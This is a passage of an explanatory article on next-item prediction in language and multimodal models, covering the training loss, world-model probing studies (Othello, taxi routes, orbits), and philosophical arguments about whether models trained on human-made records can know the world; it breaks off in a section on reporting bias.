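# Next-item prediction in language and multimodal models, and what it lets them know about the world

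## The training objective and the argument built on it

A language model is a program that estimates which word or piece of a word will follow any given stretch of text. Developers first train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, on an enormous body of text, adjusting the parameters to improve the estimates. This stage produces a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further on example conversations and people's ratings of its answers and, in recent systems, use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Researchers have also applied the first stage to images, sound and video, where the program predicts the next piece of a picture or the next frame of a video.

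Several philosophers, linguists and neuroscientists argue that prediction training inherently limits what a model can know. A base model is trained only on records that people have made, such as articles, photographs and recordings, and never handles or experiments on the things recorded. These scholars conclude that it cannot know those things, or cannot know them as people do. Whether that follows depends partly on what the training consists of.

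### How the score works

Before training starts, a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens. A token is one entry from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of entries or more. Common words are usually single tokens, and rare words split into several. At each position the model takes in all the earlier tokens and outputs a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. Training then looks up a single number in that list, the probability of the token that actually came next, and takes its negative logarithm. A probability of 1 costs nothing. The cost climbs steeply as the probability approaches zero. The loss, which training pushes down, is the average cost:

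loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, N is the number of tokens predicted, and p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigned to that token given the earlier ones.

Take the sentence "The kettle began to boil", treat each word as one token, and start after "The". The probabilities are invented.

| Earlier text | Actual next token | Probability | −ln p |
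|---|---|---|---|
| The | kettle | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| The kettle | began | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The kettle began | to | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| The kettle began to | boil | 0.4 | 0.92 |

The four negative log probabilities add up to 10.35, so the loss on this sentence, which is their average, is about 2.59. Most of it comes from "kettle", since almost any noun can follow "The". Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.000032, the model's probability for the whole continuation, and the negative logarithm of that number is again 10.35. Lowering the loss is therefore the same as raising the probability of the recorded text, which statisticians call maximum likelihood estimation.

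Suppose an adjustment to the parameters raises the probability of "boil" from 0.4 to 0.6. The loss falls to about 2.49. The probability of some other continuation, perhaps "whistle", must fall, though a kettle may well begin to whistle and other documents in the data will push that probability up. The calculation contains no term for truth, so the loss is computed in the same way for a sentence about a kettle that never existed as for a sentence from an eyewitness.

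During prediction training, a base model's output doesn't affect what it receives next. The next input is always the recorded token, so the text continues with "boil" even if the model put most of its probability on "whistle". The model's output becomes part of its input only in use, when a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

### Images, sound and video

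The formula applies to any sequence of discrete items, including images that have been converted into tokens. Bai, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Modeling Enables Scalable Learning for Large Vision Models*, trained a model this way on visual data alone, with no text. Their tokenizer converts an image of 256 by 256 pixels into a 16 by 16 grid of tokens, each one of 8,192 possible codes. They read each grid row by row and joined up to sixteen images, such as the frames of a video, into one sequence. The network was nearly identical to LLaMA, a language model from Meta, and they trained it with the loss above. A model that assigned equal probability to all 8,192 codes would have a loss of about 9.01 per token. Given seven frames of a video, the trained model produces an eighth by predicting its 256 tokens one at a time.

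In this case the objective is exactly the same, but it applies to codes rather than pixels. The tokenizer has already compressed 65,536 pixels into 256 codes, and any detail it drops cannot affect the loss. Similarly, an audio tokenizer turns short stretches of a waveform into codes, and the model predicts them in order. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Heptapod*, note that audio tokenizers designed to capture meaning are known to lose acoustic detail.

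Next-token prediction can reward rather different things in images than in text. Unlike text and sound, a picture has no natural order, and Zhu and colleagues consider the "next" token ill-defined in two dimensions. Row-by-row order is a convention, and it creates a shortcut. Neighbouring patches of an image tend to look alike, so a model can cut its loss substantially by continuing the local texture, and training does little to make it identify what the picture shows. Zhu and colleagues' own model, Heptapod, removes this shortcut by predicting the tokens at all the remaining positions at once.

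Other systems skip the codes and represent each patch of an image by an embedding, a list of real numbers, so there is no finite vocabulary to assign probabilities to. A common substitute is diffusion. In training, the developers add random noise to the true next patch, and the model, given the earlier patches, learns to recover the patch or the noise. To generate a patch, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps. The loss is a squared error, and minimizing it amounts to maximizing a lower bound on the log-probability of the data, whereas the token loss gives the log-probability itself. Both methods aim to model the distribution of what comes next, which is why Zhu and colleagues call the difference between discrete and continuous tokens "mathematically immaterial". The two losses are still different quantities, and the same paper reports that cross-entropy (the token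 loss) gives a sharper training signal, while diffusion averages its signal over many noise levels.

Video diffusion can work the same way, with earlier frames as the context and a noised frame or clip as the target. But many video generators denoise a whole clip at once from a written caption. They model which clips go with which captions, and don't predict later frames from earlier ones the way a language model predicts "boil" from "The kettle began to".

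The resemblance is weakest when the model outputs a single guess. In *Orca* (2026), the Orca Team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trained a network to take one video frame and predict the latent of the next frame, which is a list of numbers that a fixed vision program computes from that frame. Training brings the guess closer to the true list without using probabilities. If a ball on a ridge might roll left or right, a model that outputs probabilities can put half on each, but a single guess scored by squared error does best at the average of the two, where the ball will never be. *Orca* presents its "next-state prediction" as an alternative to next-token and next-frame prediction, although one of its three training losses is the ordinary next-token loss on answers to questions about videos.

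Next-item prediction covers a family of objectives that train a model to give high probability to the next element of a sequence, or to match it closely. For discrete tokens of any kind, the objective is the same as for text. The objective for diffusion conditioned on the past is closely related, and matching a single latent is analogous.

### What the objective leaves open

People who call a system "just a next-token predictor" may be referring to how developers scored it during training, the data it learned from, or what the finished program does. Arguments about what the system knows go wrong when they switch between these meanings.

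The loss does not depend on where a sequence came from. It would apply unchanged to an encyclopedia, a century of thermometer readings or a robot's log of its own movements and their results. Bai and colleagues kept the loss and nearly all of the network from language modelling but trained on pictures instead of text. The claim that a model learns only from human-made records therefore describes its data, and developers could make it false without changing the objective.

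The objective also does not determine what the trained network computes. The writer Scott Alexander argued this in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic isn't thinking about either. Alexander argues that prediction training shaped a model's internal workings in roughly the way evolution shaped the brain processes people use for arithmetic.

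Alexander's example is a study by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, of how Claude predicts the end of a line in a page of text. The model needs a running count of the characters so far. It could use a separate internal dimension for each possible count, which would take too many dimensions, or a single value that rises with the count, which would be too imprecise. The researchers found a compromise that nobody could have inferred from the loss. Claude represents the count as a position along a helix in a six-dimensional space, and it compares quantities by rotating such curves.

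This case is limited evidence, because line length is a property of the page and a model can track it without tracking anything about kettles. Alexander goes further and suggests that the inside of a model probably looks like a world model, an internal representation of a situation and how it changes. That may be right, but it needs evidence about particular models and what they must do to achieve a low loss. The training objective alone doesn't show whether a model has a world model or only statistics about words.

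### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A model learns only from the sequences in its training data.
2. Those sequences are human-made records: text, pictures, recordings and logs that exist because people wrote, filmed, selected or set them up.
3. Such records omit much about the things recorded, and the model cannot act to find out more.
4. Knowing a thing and its properties takes more than such records supply.

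Therefore these models lack knowledge of the things their training data are about, and of those things' properties.

Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, come close to stating the whole argument. They describe current generative systems as the product of largely passive training on text, images and video made by humans. The systems cannot choose what to read or ignore, and cannot direct their own learning. They ask whether a book about carpentry enables an AI to know how to make a chair, and warn that learning exclusively from human data "may" impose a ceiling, because the learner is confined to what people know and express. They also consider that a large and varied enough dataset might make agency unnecessary, since it could contain every relevant contingency. They therefore treat premise 4 as a conjecture, though one they give reasons for.

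For a base model, premise 1 is close to true by definition, apart from what the network's design contributes. Premise 2 is broadly accurate if "record" includes footage from an unattended camera that somebody installed. Premise 3 joins two claims, either of which can be true without the other, since a passive learner could have an extremely detailed dataset and a learner free to experiment could start from poor records.

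The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Records do omit things, but that alone doesn't show that they omit what knowledge requires. A photograph of a kettle is a human-made record, but if the kettle had been different, the photograph would have been different too. A model trained on photographs therefore has some indirect access to kettles, if access means any route by which facts about a thing can affect what the model represents. Anyone who defends premise 4 has to explain why indirect access cannot provide enough for knowledge, and the explanation will depend on the kind of knowledge at issue.

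### Three claims inside the conclusion

"Lacks knowledge of kettles" could mean that the word "kettle" in the model's output does not stand for kettles. This is a claim about reference, the relation between a word and the thing in the world it stands for (its referent). It could also mean that the model does not know a kettle's perceptible properties, such as how it looks, how it sounds near the boil, and how heavy it is when full. Or it could mean that the model does not know about cause and effect, so it cannot tell what would happen if someone blocked the spout, even if it knows what usually accompanies blocked spouts in the records.

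Referring to a thing, knowing how it looks or sounds, and knowing what would happen if someone acted on it can each occur without the others. Someone who has read only a medieval composer's name can ask when that composer died, and the question is about that person even though the reader has no idea how the music sounded. An engineer may know from a manual which valve will stop a leak without having seen the plant. A person who has watched hundreds of films of barometers may know exactly how the needle looks before a storm and still believe that pushing it down by hand would bring rain. Knowledge of appearances might even exist without reference. A program could place lemon yellow closer to mustard than to navy blue while, on some theories, none of its symbols refers to a colour.

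The argument's main proponents defend different parts of it. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad focuses on reference. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he compared a system that only manipulates symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. His *Language Writ Large* (2024) applies the point to ChatGPT, whose words lack direct sensorimotor grounding. Grounding is whatever connects a system's representations to the things they stand for. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller focus on meaning. *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) argues that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way to learn how expressions relate to what speakers intend by them. Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, who include the neuroscientists Paul Cisek and Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark, come closest to addressing cause and effect. In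 *Generating meaning* (2024), they hold that living things test their models of the world by acting on it, and that passive systems lack this foundation of genuine understanding.

These arguments apply to some models more than others. Bender and Koller direct theirs at training on form alone, and accept that text combined with photographs or records of interaction could teach some aspects of meaning. Even *Shared worlds, shared minds* allows that models with additional senses might gain a more grounded understanding of concepts such as force and temperature. The claim about perceptible properties is strongest against text-only models, and its proponents expect it to weaken as models train on other kinds of data. More video would not weaken the claim about cause and effect, because the model would still only be watching.

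A blunter version of the argument, without these distinctions, is common in the press. The critic Tyler Austin Harper wrote in *The Atlantic* in June 2025 that large language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". Kelsey Piper attacked that sentence in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. The word "understand" also causes problems in the scholarly debate, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) drops it at the outset to avoid merely verbal disputes.

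Opponents of the argument also dispute different parts of it. *Understanding AI* (2024) holds that large bodies of text somehow mirror the world and that language models already have an elementary semantic grounding. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses the example of a transcript in which a student questions a physics professor to argue that predicting such text requires understanding the world it is about. Both replies deny premise 4, at least for some kinds of knowledge. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruno and Hupkes, 2024) lists Piantadosi and Hill, Mollo and Millière, Pavlick, and Mandelkern and Linzen among those who either disagree with Bender and Koller about whether meaning can be learned from form or think that the training signal of at least some models already goes beyond form.

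In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) dispute the second half of premise 3. They accept much of the theory behind Pezzulo and colleagues' work, including the idea that brains learn by predicting their sensory input, but think the passivity of language models is mostly a matter of degree. A deployed model's output ends up on web pages and in plans that people carry out, and some of the consequences can in principle return as text in a later model's training data. They conceded that this loop was not yet closed, or at least not fast, because developers trained a new generation only about once a year and the effects of a model's output mostly did not feed back into that training.

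## What a model must learn to predict the next item well

Premise 4 of the argument is that knowing a thing takes more than records of it can supply. A common reply is that predicting records accurately requires learning a great deal about whatever produced them. Part of this reply is mathematical, and the rest is a claim about trained networks that researchers have tested on board games, taxi routes and planetary orbits.

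### The two parts of the loss

Take one stretch of earlier text, c. Let p(x | c) be the probability that token x really follows c in the data, and let q(x | c) be the probability the model gives to x. (The formula in the first section used p for the model's probabilities.) The expected loss after c is the average of −log q, with each token weighted by how often it really comes next. Adding and subtracting log p splits that average in two:

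−Σ p(x | c) log q(x | c) = −Σ p(x | c) log p(x | c) + Σ p(x | c) log [p(x | c) / q(x | c)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data. The second is the divergence of the model from the data, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Averaging over all contexts gives:

expected loss = entropy + divergence

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, which equals about 0.693 of the units in the kettle table.

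Entropy measures how uncertain the next token remains for a predictor that knows the exact probabilities. Suppose that "boil" follows "The kettle began to" 60% of the time and "whistle" the other 40%. Even a perfect predictor has an average loss of 0.971 bits here, which training cannot lower. The divergence is the extra loss from having the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right. A model that gave each word a probability of one half would have an average loss of 1 bit, so its divergence would be 0.029 bits.

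Training can reduce only the divergence. Developers cannot tell from the loss how much divergence remains, because nobody knows the true entropy of ordinary text. Researchers who generate their own data can calculate the remaining divergence. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained networks on the output of a small random process and subtracted the lowest achievable loss from the measured loss.

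Zero divergence would be a very demanding standard. The probability of a passage is the product of its next-token probabilities, so a model that gave exactly the right probability to each possible next token after every possible context would also give the right probability to every continuation, however long.

### What tracking a hidden state is worth

A hidden state is a fact about the process that produces a sequence. It affects what comes next but does not appear in the sequence. For example, a diarist might end each entry with the question "Was the grass wet?" and a one-word answer. The answer depends on whether it rained overnight, which the diary never mentions. After rain (state A), the answer is "yes" with probability 0.9, and after a dry night (state B), with probability 0.1. The two states are equally likely.

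Half the answers are "yes", so a model that ignores the weather can do no better than assign "yes" a probability of 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1 bit per answer. A model that has worked out the weather has an average loss of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.469 bits. Tracking the weather therefore lowers the loss by 0.531 bits per answer.

The model can achieve this only if the rest of the entry contains signs of the weather, such as a dripping gutter or muddy boots. These signs will often be weak. If they justify 80% confidence in rain, the best probability for "yes" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, which is 0.74. The figures in the table apply when signs of a dry night are as common and as strong as signs of rain.

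| What the entry reveals about the weather | Best probability of "yes" | Expected loss (bits) | Saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 80% confidence in one state | 0.74 or 0.26 | 0.827 | 0.173 |
| The state for certain | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |

So the loss rewards the right degree of confidence about the rain, given the evidence in the text. Any calculation that produces a probability of 0.74 from the mentions of gutters and boots reduces the loss by the same amount, whether or not some part of the network corresponds to rain.

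### The argument that prediction requires understanding

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made the best-known version of the argument in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had suggested that next-token prediction might help a model match human performance but not surpass it. Sutskever answered that predicting the next token well requires understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He argued that compressing the statistical regularities in text requires working out what in the world produces them. People write as they do because of their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a good enough predictor would have to infer those too. It could then extrapolate to what an unusually wise person would write, even if no such person existed.

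Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, argued along similar lines a month later in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He wrote that a language model's task is to model "the thoughts in your mind whose shadow is your text output". He also argued that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The person who made the list only had to multiply. A model reading from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes, which is far harder when the numbers are large. Human ability therefore doesn't limit how hard the prediction task can be.

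The list of primes also exposes a gap in the argument. The product determines the two primes, so once the product is given, the entropy of what follows is practically zero. A network that cannot factor large numbers will still have a high loss there. Factoring would lower the loss, but training won't necessarily produce a network that can do it.

The diary example supports Sutskever and Yudkowsky when a text contains signs of what caused it. Connor Blake, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how anyone knows that a model can extract enough from the "shadow", given how imprecise language is and how many mistakes people make. The decomposition partly answers his question. Anything the text leaves undetermined is part of the entropy, including information lost before training began, and guessing at it does not lower the loss.

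### Two worlds, one best predictor

Even unlimited text would leave some facts about its source undetermined. Suppose one machine tosses a single fair coin forever, while another alternates between a red coin and a blue coin, both fair. The two machines produce every sequence of heads and tails with the same probability, so the same predictor is optimal for both, and training on these sequences cannot reveal which machine produced them. The same holds for any two worlds that give every sequence the same probability. In the decomposition, p is then the same for both, and so is the q that brings the divergence to zero.

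A hidden Markov model is an imaginary machine that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each move. Infinitely many different machines of this kind can generate the same process, as Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) note in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*.

The diary has the same ambiguity. It may have rained on the nights it describes, or the diarist may be a novelist who tossed a coin for each night's weather and wrote an entry to match. If the entries have the same frequencies either way, tracking invented rain improves a model's predictions exactly as much as tracking real rain. Other records can help distinguish the two cases, since a real diary would match the local weather reports and an invented one would not. But worlds that produce all the same recorded sequences can still differ in other ways, including in what would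 happen if somebody intervened.

To predict optimally, a model must distinguish any two histories that lead to different futures. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) defines a belief state as any summary of the history that predicts the whole future as well as the full history does. An optimal predictor needs at least that much information. It can therefore learn about Sutskever's "underlying reality" only insofar as differences in that reality show up in the sequences.

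### Othello boards

In the best-known test of whether trained networks track hidden states, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022, *Emergent World Representations*) trained a small GPT-type network on transcripts of the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each new disc flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. A transcript lists only the squares played, and a disc may change colour several times after it is placed, so working out the current board takes some calculation.

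Li and colleagues trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves, written with 60 tokens, one per playable square. The training data did not include the board or the rules. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check that it had not memorized games, they trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening, a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02% on a test set that included those games.

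They then looked for the board inside the network using a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output). A two-layer probe got the contents of a square wrong 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the activations until the probe's output indicated that one square had changed. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. Even for boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This is good evidence that the network used an internal board to choose its moves.

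One weakness was that the probe had to be fairly complex, because linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, never got below a 20% error rate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that a nonlinear probe may compute the board itself instead of finding it in the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this worry. They found that a linear probe works well if it classifies discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, which is how the network encodes them. Li and colleagues had classified discs as black or white.

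Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, strengthened the result by repeating the study with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They found that all seven learned the board layout and represented it in very similar ways. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, warns that a high probe score proves little if simple features of the input are enough to predict the answer. This concern applies less to Li and colleagues' editing experiments, because they tested whether the network uses its representation of the board, not only whether a probe can read it.

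### Belief states

An Othello transcript fixes the board completely, so the network never has to be uncertain about it. Shai and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the tokens leave the hidden state in doubt. Their main data source was a hidden Markov model with three states that emits the tokens A, B and C. An observer who knows how the machine works but sees only its tokens can keep a list of probabilities for the three states and update it with Bayes's rule after each token:

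η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

Here η is the current list, T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of emitting token x while moving from each state to each other state, and **1** is a column of ones. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. This is the calculation that gave the 80% confidence in the diary example, repeated for each token.

Each such list corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state. For this machine, the points an ideal observer passes through form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on the tokens alone and searched its 64-dimensional activations for a flat two-dimensional slice that matched the ideal beliefs. They found one in which the fractal was clearly visible. When they shuffled which belief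 went with which history and repeated the search, all the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle, so the search had not imposed the pattern.

Shai and colleagues used a second machine to test whether the network keeps information that doesn't help predict the very next token. The machine emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, so a model that kept only what helps predict the next token could discard it, but the third bit is unpredictable without it. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had kept the information it would need later, although the researchers had to combine the activations of all its layers to see this.

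These machines are tiny, with three to five states and two or three tokens. The study showed that the network encodes beliefs but did not test whether it uses them. Farrugia-Roberts repeated the first experiment with 16 networks, training each for 10 million steps, ten times as long as in the original. The excess loss and the error in the encoded beliefs both fell smoothly. But in one network trained for 100 million steps, the error in the beliefs eventually began to rise and then to level off, leaving them short of the ideal. A finite transformer cannot express the exact Bayesian beliefs, and Farrugia-Roberts suggests that this network may have been settling on a close alternative that it could express.

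### Taxi routes

Accurate prediction is weaker evidence of an inner model than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of the game Connect 4. Two players drop discs into seven columns, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. If the columns are 1,000 discs tall, a program that always gives each column a probability of one seventh predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board. Very different boards can allow the same next moves, and the differences may affect which moves are legal only many moves later.

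Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They generated routes between the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides and trained networks on sequences of an origin, a destination and compass directions. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on a slightly distorted map, and some from random walks. All of them did extremely well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

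Vafa and colleagues then tested whether a network accepted the same continuations for two partial routes that had reached the same place and had the same destination. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the networks trained on the two kinds of shortest route scored 0.10 and 0.05, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The street map they reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate gave a much better map.

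The failures affected how well the networks handled detours. Vafa and colleagues forced detours by replacing some turns with the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability. The network trained on shortest routes completed only 6% of its trips when one turn in ten was replaced. The random-walk network still completed 93% with half its turns replaced.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas changed the interpretation of part of this in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), where they found a highly accurate map inside the random-walk network. They could read the taxi's current position from the network's activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the encoded position to place the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its goal. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network then chose the move that led to the goal from the new position, which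 it never did without the edit.

The network's mistakes came mainly from losing track of the current position. It stores thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their codes overlap. On long rides still far from their destination, which were very rare in training, the signal for the current position weakens and the codes of other intersections interfere with it. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The score for accepting the same continuations also rose, from 0.52 to 0.69, but remained well short of 1.

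The original criticism still holds for the networks trained on shortest routes. In one of them, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 12.7% of intersections. That network did represent the direction of the destination, which helps explain how such a network can predict so well with such a poor map. Shortest routes mostly head towards their destination, so the direction and rough information about which turns are legal are usually enough to predict the next turn. A detailed map would matter mainly on detours, which the training data did not contain.

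### Orbits

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts the motion of planets also learns the law of gravity. The researchers had in mind Johannes Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict them accurately, and Isaac Newton, who later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance.

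Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun, cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins to make tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters. The transformer predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet. A network that already represented masses and distances correctly should learn Newton's law easily from such examples, but the transformer's force predictions were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best described these predictions and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

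Part of this result follows from the two-worlds limit. The simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another, so every planet traced an ellipse around its sun. Continuing an ellipse and calculating a force give the same predictions here, so the loss cannot favour one over the other. Their predictions would differ in a system where a passing star disturbed the planets. The force on a planet is also proportional to its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its path, so the training data contained very little information about this term in the formula. These limits don't fully explain the result, because the data did include distance from the sun, and none of the five formulas had the force falling with the square of that distance.

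In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found out more about the cause, using a simpler set-up with one planet. The 7,000 bins were one problem, because a network starts out treating neighbouring bins as unrelated and has to learn that they are close together. The original network had learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates, added a little noise to the earlier positions during training, and varied how many of those positions the network could see.

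The network given 100 earlier positions encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). The network given only two encoded the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse, because two positions are too few to fit an ellipse but enough to calculate the next step from a force. The network that fitted ellipses predicted more accurately, since a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network with the lower prediction error would therefore have meant choosing the one that represented force less well.

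### What the loss rewards and what training finds

Vafa and colleagues proved that, for any process with a finite number of states and fixed rules, such as the taxi map, a model recovers the complete set of legal sequences if and only if it is exactly right about which tokens can come next in every state. Being nearly right does not guarantee this, as the tall Connect 4 board shows.

In practice, training produces a model that is only nearly right, because the loss is an average over all tokens and mistakes in rare situations barely affect it. If the question about wet grass came up once in every 10,000 tokens, ignoring the rain would add only about 0.00005 bits to the average loss. Many other improvements may reduce the loss more and come first, and a network of limited size may never learn to account for the rain.

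The training procedure can also keep a network from learning a solution that the loss rewards. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, showed this for teacher forcing, which means feeding a model only recorded text during training. The task was to find the path to a goal in a simple branching graph. Their networks learned to read each later step off the correct steps before it, but never learned to choose the first step, which requires looking ahead.

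Changing the training objective can help. Teoh and colleagues add a second task to next-token prediction, in which the network also predicts its own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues compared two taxi networks of the same size, both trained on random walks. A probe correctly identified where a turn would lead 81.9% of the time in the network trained on tokens alone, and 94.8% of the time in the network trained with the added task.

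The choice of data made a much larger difference. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode 99.6% of intersections from the network trained on random walks, but only 17.1% from a network with the same design and loss trained on shortest routes over distorted maps. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast between the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had built. The one trained on random games still made legal moves almost every time when the researchers forced it into unusual positions, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Championship games and shortest routes leave out most of the situations in which a wrong board or map would have raised the loss.

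## What human-made records keep and what they leave out

The taxi networks had different maps because researchers gave them different routes. Nobody designs the selection in ordinary training data. People write, film and measure for their own reasons. Premise 2 of the argument groups all the results as human-made records, but these records depend on the things they are about in quite different ways.

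### Kinds of record

In *Meaning* (1957), the philosopher Paul Grice distinguished natural from non-natural meaning. Spots on the skin can mean measles in the natural sense, but if the patient turns out not to have measles, the spots didn't mean measles. Three rings on a bus bell mean "the bus is full" only because the conductor uses them to tell people so, and the conductor can be wrong. Grice also argued that a photograph of a man's wife being too familiar with somebody would inform him even if he found it by accident, whereas a drawing would inform him only if he took the artist to be telling him something.

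Testimony has non-natural meaning. If a letter describes a kettle as copper, the choice of word depends on what the writer believed and wanted the reader to believe. A photograph is more like the spots that mean measles. Light from the kettle marks the sensor whatever the photographer thinks, so someone who mistakes brass for copper still takes a photograph of brass. Sound recordings and instrument logs work the same way. People decide where to put a thermometer and how to label its readings, but the air temperature determines what those readings are.

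A language model's text about kettles is connected to actual kettles only through the model's training data and whatever a user or another program has supplied.

Pezzulo and colleagues apply the phrase "human-generated" to text, images and video. It describes a letter completely, because everything in the letter passed through a person's mind. In a photograph, it describes the choice of subject and the framing, and in a century of thermometer readings, little more than the decision to take them. Many records are mixtures, such as a press photograph with a caption that gives someone's testimony about the picture.

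### A limit on what can pass through a record

A base model depends on the world through a chain: world → record → model. Information theory puts a limit on such chains. The mutual information between two things, written I(A; B), is the number of bits by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A, on average. If the model depends on the world only through the record, then:

I(world; model) ≤ I(world; record)

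No amount of processing can extract information about the world that the record doesn't contain, a result known as the data-processing inequality. If a photograph is so blurred that every possible number plate would have produced the same smudge, no software can recover the number.

In the diary example from the previous section, whether it rained is uncertain by 1 bit, and the one-word answer about the wet grass reduces that uncertainty by 0.531 bits. A model that receives only this answer, however large, can have at most 0.531 bits of information about the night's rain.

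The inequality therefore rules out knowledge of facts that left no trace in any record, like the number of leaves on a tree that nobody described or photographed. (The model designers' choices count as part of the record here, since designers also know things about the world.) It applies to the whole collection of records, not to each one separately, and it doesn't show that records contain little. Suppose several neighbours keep diaries of the same kind and make their mistakes independently. Two diaries together carry 0.742 bits about the rain, three carry 0.862, and the total approaches one full bit as more neighbours join in. If all the neighbours copied the first diary, the total would stay at 0.531.

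The inequality also doesn't account for the work of drawing conclusions. Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions already contained information about the force that moves the planets, but Kepler and then Newton had to work it out. A model could likewise stay within the limit and still discover something that no person knew.

Training on text written by an older model adds a link to the chain, and the inequality applies again. Apart from what users, tools or human editors contribute, the new model cannot learn more about the world from that text than the older model had learned. It can also pick up mistakes the older model introduced. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, found such mistakes in the training data of LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model (one that takes both pictures and text). GPT-4 had written many of the descriptions, and some placed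 an object on the wrong side of another.

### Reporting bias

People rarely state what everyone already knows, so a model trained on text can get a distorted view of the world. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme pointed out this problem, known as reporting bias, in 2013. For example, "people murder" appears in text more often than "people breathe".

Suppose 90% of bananas are yellow, and writers mention the colour of 2% of the yellow ones and 50% of the others. For 1,000 bananas, these invented percentages give the following counts.

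| Colour | Bananas | Share whose colour writers mention | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 900 | 2% | 18 |
| Other | 100 | 50% | 50 |

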